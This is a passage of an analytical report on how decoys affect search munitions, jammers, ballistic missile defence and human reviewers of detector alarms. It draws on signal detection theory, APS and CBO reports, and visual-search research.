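An enemy who knows roughly where the munition will look can reduce this advantage by putting decoys there. Doubling the number of false targets within one unit of the centre would lower the munition's chance of attacking the real target from 54% to 48% and raise its chance of attacking a false one from 19% to 33%. This would take 16 extra decoys, while doubling the number across the whole disc would take 390.

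### Where the number of false targets comes from

The planner needs N to set the threshold. Kish and colleagues write that all the relevant parameters can come from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (a list of its units and equipment). Rosario calls this intelligence "readily available", but also says battlefields remain highly uncertain despite intelligence efforts.

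A planner might learn from an order of battle how many launchers a brigade has, but is much less likely to learn how many inflatable launchers the brigade put out that morning. An order of battle also does not count wrecks or civilian lorries. In Kosovo, NATO could not establish the number of decoys even after the war.

The number also depends on the target and the place. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) notes that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert would make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. He writes that previous analyses found the rate of false attacks to be the most critical factor in these munitions' success. In his example of a 50 km² search area, the chance of success begins to fall rapidly once that rate exceeds one per 100 km².

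This rate is the density of false targets times F, so the planner would need to know both how many decoys there are and how often these particular decoys fool the sensor. The manufacturer can measure F only for the objects it has tested.

Rosario advises a planner who is unsure of N to overestimate it. The actual chance of a false attack will then be below the cap, and he expects the threshold to stay close to the best one. The example with a 20% cap supports the first claim but not the second.

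| Planner expects | Actual number | Attacks real target | Attacks false target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 48% | 20% |
| 25 | 50 | 42% | 35% |
| 50 | 50 | 31% | 20% |
| 50 | 25 | 33% | 11% |

A planner who expects 50 false targets when there are only 25 keeps false attacks well below the limit the commander approved, but reduces the chance of attacking the real target from 48% to 33%. The enemy can therefore benefit when the planner expects decoys that aren't there. If the planner expects 25 false targets and there are 50, the munition attacks a false target 35% of the time, far above the limit.

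A more detailed estimate gives the enemy another opportunity for deception. Kish's hypothetical commander has a map that divides the search area into zones with different densities of false targets. The munition uses a stricter criterion for identifying targets in crowded zones than in sparse ones. If the enemy moved its decoys into a zone marked as sparse after the map was drawn, the munition would use its most lenient criterion where the decoys were. A planner could correct the map during the campaign only if the sensors' reports revealed the change.

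Rosario describes two checks of the theory by fellow officers. One ran simulated munitions against various numbers of false targets and found that the frequency of success closely matched the formula. The other used a remote-controlled car with a camera that looked for coloured shapes. Both are useful checks on the mathematics, but because the experimenters chose the false targets themselves, neither tested whether a planner could find out N in a war.

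### When the same decoy fools every munition

The formula also assumes that the sensor's errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. For a single munition, this still allows the false targets to be a mixture of good and bad decoys. Because the sensor scans each object only once, only the decoys' average F matters, as long as they are scattered at random.

The assumption fails if nobody knows whether a new type of decoy works against the sensor. In the example with 25 false targets, F is 2.5%. Suppose instead that F is equally likely to be zero or 5%. The average is the same, but the munition will attack the real target either 72% or 41% of the time. A commander who launches 20 munitions of the same type should expect either about 14 successes or about eight, rather than the 11 calculated from the average F, because F is the same for all 20.

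Errors are also correlated when two munitions examine the same object. Jacques says that treating them as uncorrelated is "not strictly valid" and gives an example with three kinds of false target, which make up 60%, 10% and 30% of all false targets. The sensor reports 5% of the first kind as real, 10% of the second and 20% of the third, for an average of 10%. But if one munition has already reported a false target as real, the object probably belongs to a more convincing kind, and the chance that a second munition will make the same error rises to 14.5%.

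The rate of false attacks affects whether it helps to require a second munition to confirm the target before either attacks. Jacques simulated two munitions flying the same path, each with an 80% chance of recognising a real target and a warhead that destroys the target in 80% of attacks. When a munition would make one false attack per 20 km², confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. When it would make only one per 200 km², confirmation lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because both munitions recognised a real target only 64% of the time.

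These results assume independent errors, so they probably overstate the benefit. In Jacques's three-kind example, the errors are only weakly correlated, and a second look would still eliminate about 85% of the false reports. Good decoys could make the correlation much stronger. If one false target in ten is a decoy that always fools the sensor and the other nine never do, the average F is still 10%, but the second munition would confirm every false report by the first.

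Jacques suggests sending munitions along offset paths or from different directions so that they see the same object from different angles. This could expose a decoy that looks convincing from only one side, but would do little against one convincing from every side.

Flying in opposite directions also helps because if one munition meets a false target before the real target, the other meets that false target afterwards. In Jacques's simulation with one false attack per 20 km² and no confirmation, two munitions destroyed the target 26% of the time on opposing paths, compared with 20% on the same path.

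### A jammer that can afford mistakes

Decoys do less damage to a system that can keep operating after being fooled. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (Costa and Sagduyu, 2024) models a jammer that listens for radio transmissions and transmits interference when its classifier detects one. A second transmitter sends empty decoy messages when the real transmitter is silent. The jammer cannot tell the two apart, so it wastes energy on the decoys.

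The jammer's average power is fixed, so if decoys trigger it more often, it must use less power each time, and more real messages get through. In the simulation, the real transmitter was active 60% of the time. Filling all the remaining time with decoys reduced the jamming power by about 4%, and by more than 7% when real messages were less frequent.

These figures are surprisingly low. By the paper's formula, a jammer that detected every transmission and never mistook silence for a signal would have to cut its power by 40% when decoys filled the remaining time. The reported cut was only 4%, which suggests that either the classifier raised many false alarms during silence or the percentage refers to a decibel scale.

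Costa and Sagduyu also measured how old the receiver's latest information became before a new message arrived. Decoys reduced the average peak age by more than 8%, and by more than 11% when the real transmitter was active only 20% of the time. This benefit is modest and depends on favourable conditions. In the model, the jammer receives a stronger signal from the decoy transmitter than from the real one, for instance because the decoy is on a drone that flies closer.

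A jammer that responds to a decoy is only slightly weakened and can still jam the next real message, whereas a search munition that attacks a false target has used its only warhead. The jammer can therefore keep a lenient threshold while it has plenty of energy, but the munition needs a strict one until the end of its flight.

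## Missile defence against warheads mixed with decoys

Unlike a search munition, a missile defence has more than one shot, but usually too few to fire at everything that might be a warhead. It can't tolerate mistakes as the jammer can, because a single nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the midcourse phase) before they re-enter the atmosphere. Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. Spent rocket stages and loose hardware also travel with the warheads as clutter. Missile engineers use the term "discrimination" for picking out the warheads from the other objects.

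In *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Weiner and Rocklin (1994) calculated how well a defence must distinguish warheads from decoys. Both worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had studied missile defence since the early 1960s.

### The k factor and the number of interceptors

Weiner and Rocklin describe a sensor by its k factor, the distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the score curves for decoys and warheads. A sensor with a k of zero does no better than chance at telling them apart. The k factor is the same measure as d′, so the example detector has a k of 2.56.

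If the defence fires once at every object it takes for a warhead, then on average

interceptors used = warheads × true-positive rate + decoys × false-positive rate

In one of Weiner and Rocklin's examples, a single warhead arrives with ten decoys, and every interceptor destroys its target. The table applies their formula to a defence designed to stop the warhead 90% of the time. The last column doubles the number of decoys.

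| k factor | False-positive rate | Interceptors needed, 10 decoys | Interceptors needed, 20 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 61% | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A defence can therefore make up for a poor sensor by buying more interceptors, but Weiner and Rocklin warn that this becomes expensive when k is low. The interceptors that protect the United States cost about $70 million each, according to the American Physical Society. At that price, the defence in the table spends about $93 million on each warhead when k is 3 and about $490 million when k is 1.

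The number of decoys also matters much more when they are convincing. With ten extra decoys, the defence needs six more interceptors when k is 1, but less than half an interceptor more when k is 3.

Better sensors raise k only up to a limit. They reduce measurement errors, which widen both curves, but differences among warheads and among decoys widen the curves too. If the attacker has matched warheads and decoys well, the curves overlap even for a perfect sensor.

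### The order of moves

Weiner and Rocklin treat the contest as a game with three moves. First, long before any attack, the defence chooses how many interceptors to build and how good its sensors will be. The attacker then chooses how many warheads and decoys to load. Finally, the defence sets its threshold as the attack arrives.

A missile can lift only so much weight, so the attacker has to give up warheads to make room for decoys:

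warheads + (decoys / decoys that fit in place of one warhead) = most warheads the missiles can carry

Heavy decoys can closely resemble warheads, but a missile can carry only a few of them in place of each warhead. It can carry many light decoys, but these usually resemble warheads less closely, which gives the defence a higher k.

The attacker in the model knows how many interceptors the defence has and may know k, but doesn't know the threshold. The defence must therefore prepare for the mix of warheads and decoys that would do the most harm even if the defence used the best threshold against it.

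Because the defence moves last, it may be able to observe the whole attack before firing, which the search munition could not do. It can then rank all the objects by score and, if it has ten interceptors, fire them at the top ten without estimating the ratio of decoys to warheads. Weiner and Rocklin find that this always works better than judging each object as it arrives. However, it uses every interceptor on one attack, so a defence that expects another soon afterwards still has to decide how many to hold back.

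### Ten warheads or a hundred decoys

In Weiner and Rocklin's main example of the attacker's choice, the missiles can carry ten warheads, and the attacker can replace each warhead with ten decoys. The sensor has a k of 3, and the defence has eight, ten or twelve interceptors that never miss. The table gives the average number of warheads that get through, calculated from the formula above.

| Warheads | Decoys | Prevalence | 8 interceptors | 10 interceptors | 12 interceptors |
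|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 20 | 29% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 30 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 40 | 13% | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 50 | 9% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Against eight interceptors, the attacker does best with no decoys at all. Against ten, it should replace about two warheads, and against twelve, three or four. The reason is simple accounting. When the defence fires everything it has,

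warheads that get through = warheads − interceptors + interceptors wasted on decoys

Replacing one warhead with ten decoys leaves the attacker with one fewer warhead, so it helps the attacker only if the decoys draw more than one extra interceptor.

A defence with eight interceptors facing nine warheads has to set a strict threshold for firing, so ten decoys draw only 0.27 shots on average. The warhead the attacker gave up for those decoys would have added one to the number getting through, while the decoys add only about a quarter of one. With ten interceptors, the defence can use a more lenient threshold, and the first ten decoys draw 1.28 shots. The next ten draw slightly more than one shot and the ten after that slightly less, so the attacker should stop at 20. With twelve interceptors, the threshold is more lenient still, and the attacker gains from adding decoys beyond 20.

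Extra interceptors still help the defence. The worst attack gets two warheads through against eight interceptors, 0.29 against ten and 0.14 against twelve. But extra interceptors also make decoys more attractive to the attacker. Precision is misleading here too, because it is 100% when two warheads get through and only 77% when 0.29 do.

These results depend heavily on k, and this attacker would gain far more from making decoys more like warheads than from adding more decoys. If k were 1, ten decoys would draw 2.4 of the eight interceptors, and the attacker should use them. With ten interceptors, the worst attack would then get about three warheads through instead of 0.29. With k still at 3, fitting 20 decoys in place of each warhead would raise that figure only from 0.29 to 0.56.

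If the defence has a good enough sensor and enough interceptors, the attacker again does best without decoys. Weiner and Rocklin show this for a defence with two successive layers, in which each interceptor fails 5% of the time and the sensors have k factors of 2.56 and 4. The attacker should replace 18% of the warheads with decoys when the first layer has one interceptor for every warhead the missiles could carry, and none when it has more than 1.6. Above that level, decoys waste too few interceptors to justify giving up warheads, some of which would survive anyway because interceptors fail.

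### When the sensor can measure only a few objects

The discussion so far assumes that the sensor measures every object equally well. In practice, an attacker can release more objects than the sensor has time to measure precisely. Weiner and Rocklin call light decoys used in large numbers for this purpose "traffic decoys". These decoys exploit the limit on how many objects the sensor can examine, whereas Ukraine's crews on a night of heavy attacks are limited in how much they can fire.

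In the earlier example, a warhead travels with ten decoys. If a sensor with a k of 3 can measure all 11 objects, one interceptor stops the warhead about 82% of the time. If it can measure only five, the warhead is more likely than not to be among the six unmeasured objects. The defence's best option is then to fire at any measured object that looks like a warhead, and fire any remaining interceptors at random among the unmeasured ones. By the paper's formulas, one interceptor stops the warhead only 45% of the time in this case, and the defence needs five to reach 81%.

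Weiner and Rocklin's solution is to put a coarse "bulk filter" in front of the precise sensor. The filter roughly measures every object and sorts the objects into three groups. The defence treats the most warhead-like group as warheads and the least warhead-like as decoys, and uses the precise sensor on the group in between.

In the example, the filter has a k of 1, while the precise sensor has a k of 3 but can examine only three of the 11 objects. With one interceptor, the warhead would get through 69% of the time if the defence used either the filter alone or the precise sensor on three objects picked at random. If the filter sends its three most suspicious objects to the precise sensor, the warhead gets through about 40% of the time. The filter helps by raising the precise sensor's chance of examining the warhead from 27% to 61%.

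Suppose the attacker releases 100 traffic decoys instead of ten. If the defender looked at three objects chosen at random, they would include the warhead 3% of the time. Choosing them with the same filter would raise this to 18%. But crude decoys should be easier to recognise. If the filter's k against them were 3, the three objects it chose would include the warhead 84% of the time.

A defence therefore needs a filter for the crude decoys, a precise sensor for the better ones, and enough interceptors for the decoys that fool both. Weiner and Rocklin expect an attacker to exploit whichever is weakest.

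### Making warheads look like decoys

Attackers can bring the two score curves closer together by making decoys look like warheads (simulation) or making warheads look like decoys (anti-simulation).

The American Physical Society describes an attacker who encloses the warhead in a balloon of metal-coated plastic and releases it among similar empty balloons. The defence's radar detects the balloons but not what is inside them. The attacker can also give each balloon a different shape, coating or temperature, so that the warhead's balloon does not stand out. If the balloon is large, an interceptor may burst it without hitting the warhead.

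Anti-simulation weakens the payload constraint that limited decoys in the ten-warhead example. A light decoy no longer has to imitate a heavy warhead, so the attacker can have both many decoys and a low k. Anti-simulation also defeats the coarse filter, which relies on cheap decoys being easy to recognise.

Attackers can also obscure everything, which Weiner and Rocklin call masking. The American Physical Society considers a high-altitude nuclear explosion an especially effective way to do this. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a region of ionised gas more than 400 km across, which would block the signals of early-warning radars. Higher-frequency radars might still track objects in the region, but telling those objects apart would be much harder.

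### The American system and its tests

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that destroys an object in space by steering itself into it. From about a minute before impact, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects objects only as points of light, and it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

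The American Physical Society concludes that the US system of 44 ground-based interceptors cannot reliably distinguish warheads from decoys, and that over the next 15 years it will not reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out. If one missile released a warhead and ten indistinguishable decoys, firing four interceptors at each of the 11 objects would use up all 44. Ten missiles without decoys would require 40 to 50.

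The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests since 1999. These hits are evidence that the kill vehicle can find and strike an object in space, but little evidence that it can pick out a warhead hidden among similar balloons. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In Weiner and Rocklin's terms, they chose a high k. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

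The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is more positive. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), states that the system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all the supporting sensors are working. The previous year's chapter made nearly the same claim. DOT&E's assessment is compatible with the physicists' view because it does not credit the system with stopping warheads hidden among good decoys.

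Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports that the test office found serious gaps in the simulation tools used to assess new interceptors, so simulation may not make up for what the tests left out. Sherman also reports that the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep up with increasingly sophisticated countermeasures. The agency disputed the first edition of the physicists' study, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

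### More layers and better sensors

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s, and cites the lives that missile defences saved in the recent war in the Middle East. That record is good evidence for the value of missile defence against shorter-range weapons. It is weak evidence that defences can tell warheads from decoys, because many of the interceptors used there, including Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind the warheads.

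The most common way to reduce the number of warheads that get through is to add layers of defence. If each of two layers stops 90% of warheads and their failures are independent, only 1% get through. But if half of each layer's failures come from warheads whose disguise works against both layers, about 5% get through, and a third layer with similar sensors would barely help.

The American Physical Society objects to using the Navy's Aegis interceptors as a second layer because they also hit warheads in space and so face the same decoys. A ship destroyed an intercontinental-range target in 2020, but under highly favourable conditions. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* adds that the target was simple. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who wrote the article, also led the Society's study, so the article is not an independent assessment.

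A defensive layer inside the atmosphere could distinguish warheads from decoys because air resistance separates out the light objects. According to the American Physical Society, this happens only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor must be based nearby to use those seconds, so each site can protect only a city or a base. The Army's THAAD interceptors could form such a layer, but they would need to be much faster.

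Better sensors would help the existing interceptors directly. When two sensors make independent measurements, their k factors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined k = √(k₁² + k₂²)

Two sensors with a k of 2 have a combined k of 2.8. In the example with one warhead and ten decoys, this would reduce the number of interceptors needed from 3.3 to 1.5. The gain disappears if a balloon hides the warhead from both sensors.

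In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies recommended rebuilding the midcourse system so that high-resolution radars and infrared sensors would observe the objects for long periods and share their data. It also wanted the defence to fire an interceptor, check the result and fire again only if necessary. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead, including a large new radar in Alaska. The American Physical Society finds that the system still has only a limited ability to combine radar data with data from the kill vehicle's own sensors, though the next interceptor will probably improve this.

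The defender also has to assess what each interceptor destroyed, and damage assessment was already difficult in Kosovo. The Missile Defense Agency has put simple infrared detectors on 22 satellites to observe the flash of each collision. The American Physical Society thinks the detectors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a burst balloon, but is less sure that they could distinguish a destroyed warhead from a piece of the rocket.

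The next interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which will let it attack several objects. In Weiner and Rocklin's model, this is equivalent to having a larger stock of interceptors. The extra kill vehicles won't make it easier to tell warheads from decoys. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on 31 of these interceptors, or about $580 million each.

### Interception before the decoys come out

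An interceptor that reaches the missile while its engines are still burning need not find the warhead among decoys, because the missile has not released the decoys yet. According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, interceptors in orbit are appealing because they would add a new layer of defence. The Pentagon has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop these interceptors.

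The defence has little time to intercept North Korea's Hwasong-18, because its solid fuel accelerates it quickly. In the American Physical Society's model, the defence could calculate where to aim about 45 seconds after launch, and would have to hit the missile by 145 seconds to protect Boston. In those 100 seconds, even an interceptor that accelerates to 5 km per second would travel less than 500 km. In the study, no position at sea or in the air is both close enough and safe from North Korean defences.

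Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over North Korea, but each spends most of its time over other parts of the world. The study estimates that the United States would need at least 1,600 of them to always have one within reach of a single Hwasong-18, and about 16,000 to stop ten launched together. The slower-burning Hwasong-15 would require a quarter as many. An attacker can therefore overload this layer with real missiles instead of decoys, since each additional Hwasong-18 in a simultaneous launch would require roughly 1,600 more interceptors.

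Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, reach similar numbers with a different model. They estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States would then have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. Lair and colleagues also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

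Intercepting missiles this early also brings back the problem of false alarms. The estimates above assume that the defence fires almost automatically, with no time to check whether the launch is an intercontinental missile, another kind of rocket or a deliberate trick. A mistaken shot would waste an interceptor. Interceptors would also often be aimed at a point over China, and parts of them would come down in China or Russia.

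### How hard it is to make good decoys

The case against midcourse defence assumes that an enemy can make decoys that work. Weiner and Rocklin's analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because a heavy decoy displaces warheads and a light one is usually a poor match for a warhead. North Korea has not demonstrated countermeasures in tests of its long-range missiles. An attacker who has never tried a decoy in space cannot know its k against American sensors, and a balloon that failed to inflate properly could reveal the warhead.

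The American Physical Society accepts that a country might need flight tests to be confident in decoys that imitate warheads, but argues that engineers could adequately test balloons for anti-simulation, which disguises a warhead as a decoy, on the ground without being observed. US intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would have simple balloon decoys by the time they tested intercontinental missiles, and that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell them the technology. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that returns a similar radar echo.

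This evidence makes it risky to build a defence on the assumption that North Korean decoys would fail, though it doesn't prove they would work. The risk is greater because the attacker chooses its decoys after seeing what the defence has built. The Heritage Foundation (2026), which supports missile defence, also predicts that North Korean and Iranian missiles and countermeasures may become much more sophisticated as the technology gets cheaper.

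The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on costs, warns that Golden Dome could provoke the same kind of reaction. It says the system could prompt regional adversaries to build more long-range missiles or pursue better countermeasures, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The $1.2 trillion estimate is for what the CBO calls "one illustrative approach" (Hussein, 2026), and space-based interceptors account for about 70% of it. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the cost at about $185 billion and says the CBO did not estimate the cost of the system he is building.

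Guetlein has since described a more modest first stage. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, it should deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, or a strike aimed at killing American leaders. It will rely largely on equipment the Pentagon already owns, and new sensors are not due until the second stage in 2035. Unless the system gets better at telling warheads from decoys before then, a limited attack with good decoys could still exhaust the midcourse interceptors.

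## Operators flooded with false alarms

Missile defences can run out of interceptors, but in many other systems human attention runs out first, because a person has to look at each report before anyone acts on it. Decoys can take up all of that person's time even if nobody fires at them. They also make real targets rare among the objects the person sees, and they reduce trust in the detector.

The remedy depends on how the false alarms have affected reviewers. They may have become worse at telling real targets from fakes, which in signal detection theory is a loss of sensitivity, measured as a lower d′. Or they may judge as well as before but require more evidence before reporting a target, which is a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold may be the right choice when real targets are rare.

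### More reports than time

Suppose a reviewer can check 60 reports an hour. The detector from the earlier example, which reports 90% of real targets and 10% of fakes, scans 20 real targets and 420 fakes each hour. It sends 18 correct reports and 42 false alarms, for a total of 60, which the reviewer can just handle. The enemy then adds 2,400 fakes an hour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received per hour | 60 | 300 |
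| Precision | 30% | 6% |
| Reports checked per hour | 60 | 60 |
| Real targets among the reports checked | 18 | 3.6 |
| Share of all real targets that the reviewer sees | 90% | 18% |

The backlog grows by 240 reports an hour. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, a report that arrives after one hour waits four hours, and one that arrives at the end of an eight-hour shift waits 32 hours. A mobile launcher would have left long before then. Taking the newest reports first lets the reviewer check them while they are fresh, but leaves four in five unreviewed.

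Trouble starts before the reports outnumber the checks, because reports arrive in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, reports arrive at random and the length of a check also varies at random. The average time between a report's arrival and the verdict, in hours, is then

average time = 1 / (reports the reviewer can check per hour − reports arriving per hour)

With 30 reports an hour, a verdict takes two minutes on average. With 54 it takes ten minutes, and with 59 it takes an hour. If 54 reports were already arriving each hour, another 50 fakes an hour would add only five false alarms but make verdicts take six times as long. The reviewer would still check every report, so a count of missed targets would not reflect the delay.

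The effect of leaving reports unchecked depends heavily on which ones are skipped. If the reviewer skips four in five at random, the true-positive rate of detector and reviewer together falls from 90% to 18%, and the false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. A single detector with the lower rates would have a d′ of about 1.1 instead of 2.56, so the system has lost sensitivity even though the reviewer judges the reports they check as well as before.

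Operators can recover most of the loss by checking the highest-scoring reports first instead of taking reports in order of arrival. In the bell-curve model, the 60 highest-scoring reports include about 13 real targets, compared with 3.6 in a random 60. Sorting by score helps much less against convincing decoys, because they score high too.

The reviewer could also try to check all 300 reports by spending 12 seconds on each. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) cites research that found time pressure increases both missed targets and false positives in visual search. A change of threshold alone would increase one kind of error and reduce the other, so an increase in both means that hurried people lose sensitivity.

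### When real targets become rare

A flood of false alarms may cause reviewers to miss more real targets even when they have time to check every report, because people are more likely to overlook things they rarely find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects on a noisy background. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare, although they were under no time pressure.

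For someone reviewing a detector's reports, the relevant prevalence is the detector's precision, the share of its reports that are real targets. In the queue example, precision fell from 30% to 6%. If the reviewer then missed 30% of the real targets they looked at, they would find only about 2.5 of the 20 real targets each hour. This estimate is pessimistic because 6% is less extreme than the 1% prevalence in the experiment.

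Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one but no less able to tell targets from non-targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches at low target prevalence (1–30%) and at medium prevalence (40–60%). People's thresholds for reporting a target were stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

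The true shift in threshold may be smaller. Small studies in the collection tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria.

The effect was about one standard deviation larger when the experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right. At low prevalence, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. People rarely get such prompt feedback outside the laboratory, so Caruso and colleagues think that experiments which provide it may exaggerate the effect. In some tasks where people sort objects one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start to accept weaker examples of a category as it becomes rarer. An image analyst who never learns which reports were false might therefore become too lenient.

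The best evidence from working professionals comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, which they knew was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

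A change of threshold explains these results less well than it explains the laboratory experiments. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. The bell-curve model predicts a drop to about 10% if rarity only made them stricter. They may also have been less able to tell diseased cases from healthy ones in the clinic, where they work under different conditions. But with 50 healthy cases, the gap between 20% and 10% is five women, which could be due to chance.

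Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that screeners, too, miss rare targets, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The rarity of each type of target also affects how often it is found. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Even so, the result suggests that a reviewer who sees many tanks could still overlook a single rocket launcher.

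A recent experiment challenges the view that the threshold explains most of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched online for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants were asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

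Mind wandering would reduce sensitivity, because a distracted person takes in less of the picture. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it made people slower to answer that no target was present, while people in the low-prevalence group gave that answer faster overall. Boredom and a habit of saying no early may both contribute.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting the picture into halves shown in turn. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect. Filming them improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Findings are mixed on whether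 a second reader helps. In the queue example, having two people check each report would also halve the number of reports reviewers could get through.

The effect did disappear when the experimenters asked people to pick the object that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. Picking the closest match needs no threshold, so the result supports the idea that rarity acts mainly through the threshold. The effect came back when another team added a second step, asking people whether the object they had picked was a target. Picking the likeliest object might still suit a unit that can strike only a fixed number of objects an hour, much as a missile defence with ten interceptors can fire at the ten most warhead-like objects.

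A more practical remedy is to insert known targets into the work. In 2007 Wolfe's team tried seven measures, and the only one that helped was bursts of pictures with frequent targets and immediate feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts also increased false alarms, as a more lenient threshold would.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target, with and without 50 additional displays that provided feedback. About half the students saw these in a burst, and the others saw them scattered singly through the search as "probes" that always contained a known target. Both methods raised the share of real targets found without a measurable increase in false alarms, which suggests better sensitivity. However, false alarms were so rare to begin with, at about 1%, that a small increase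 would have been hard to detect.

In a further experiment the students looked for two kinds of target, and probes helped mainly with the kind shown in the probes. Eye tracking showed that probes drew people's gaze towards objects with similar features. An army could insert pictures of known launchers into an analyst's queue, but they would do little to help the analyst find a new model. The probes would also take time, making up ten of the reviewer's 60 checks an hour at the ratio Becker and colleagues used.

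Probes may work less well outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each mammogram. Airports already project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Telling people that prevalence has changed may not be enough either. Tai and colleagues had 48 students play firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a smoke-filled virtual building. The students trained with an average of two or six explosives among 25 cylinders, then received accurate instructions about whether that number would change. Students who then faced fewer explosives than in training removed more harmless cylinders than students whose number stayed the same. When decoys suddenly appear, operators may likewise keep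 the lenient threshold they learned when most objects were real at first, and become too strict only after a long run of fakes.

### Crying wolf

People can also learn to ignore an alarm that is often false. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. When more of the warnings were false, the pilots complied with them less. Their flying improved, presumably because they gave the warnings less attention.

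Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts of possible conflicts between aircraft at five American control centres. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But the experienced controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often.

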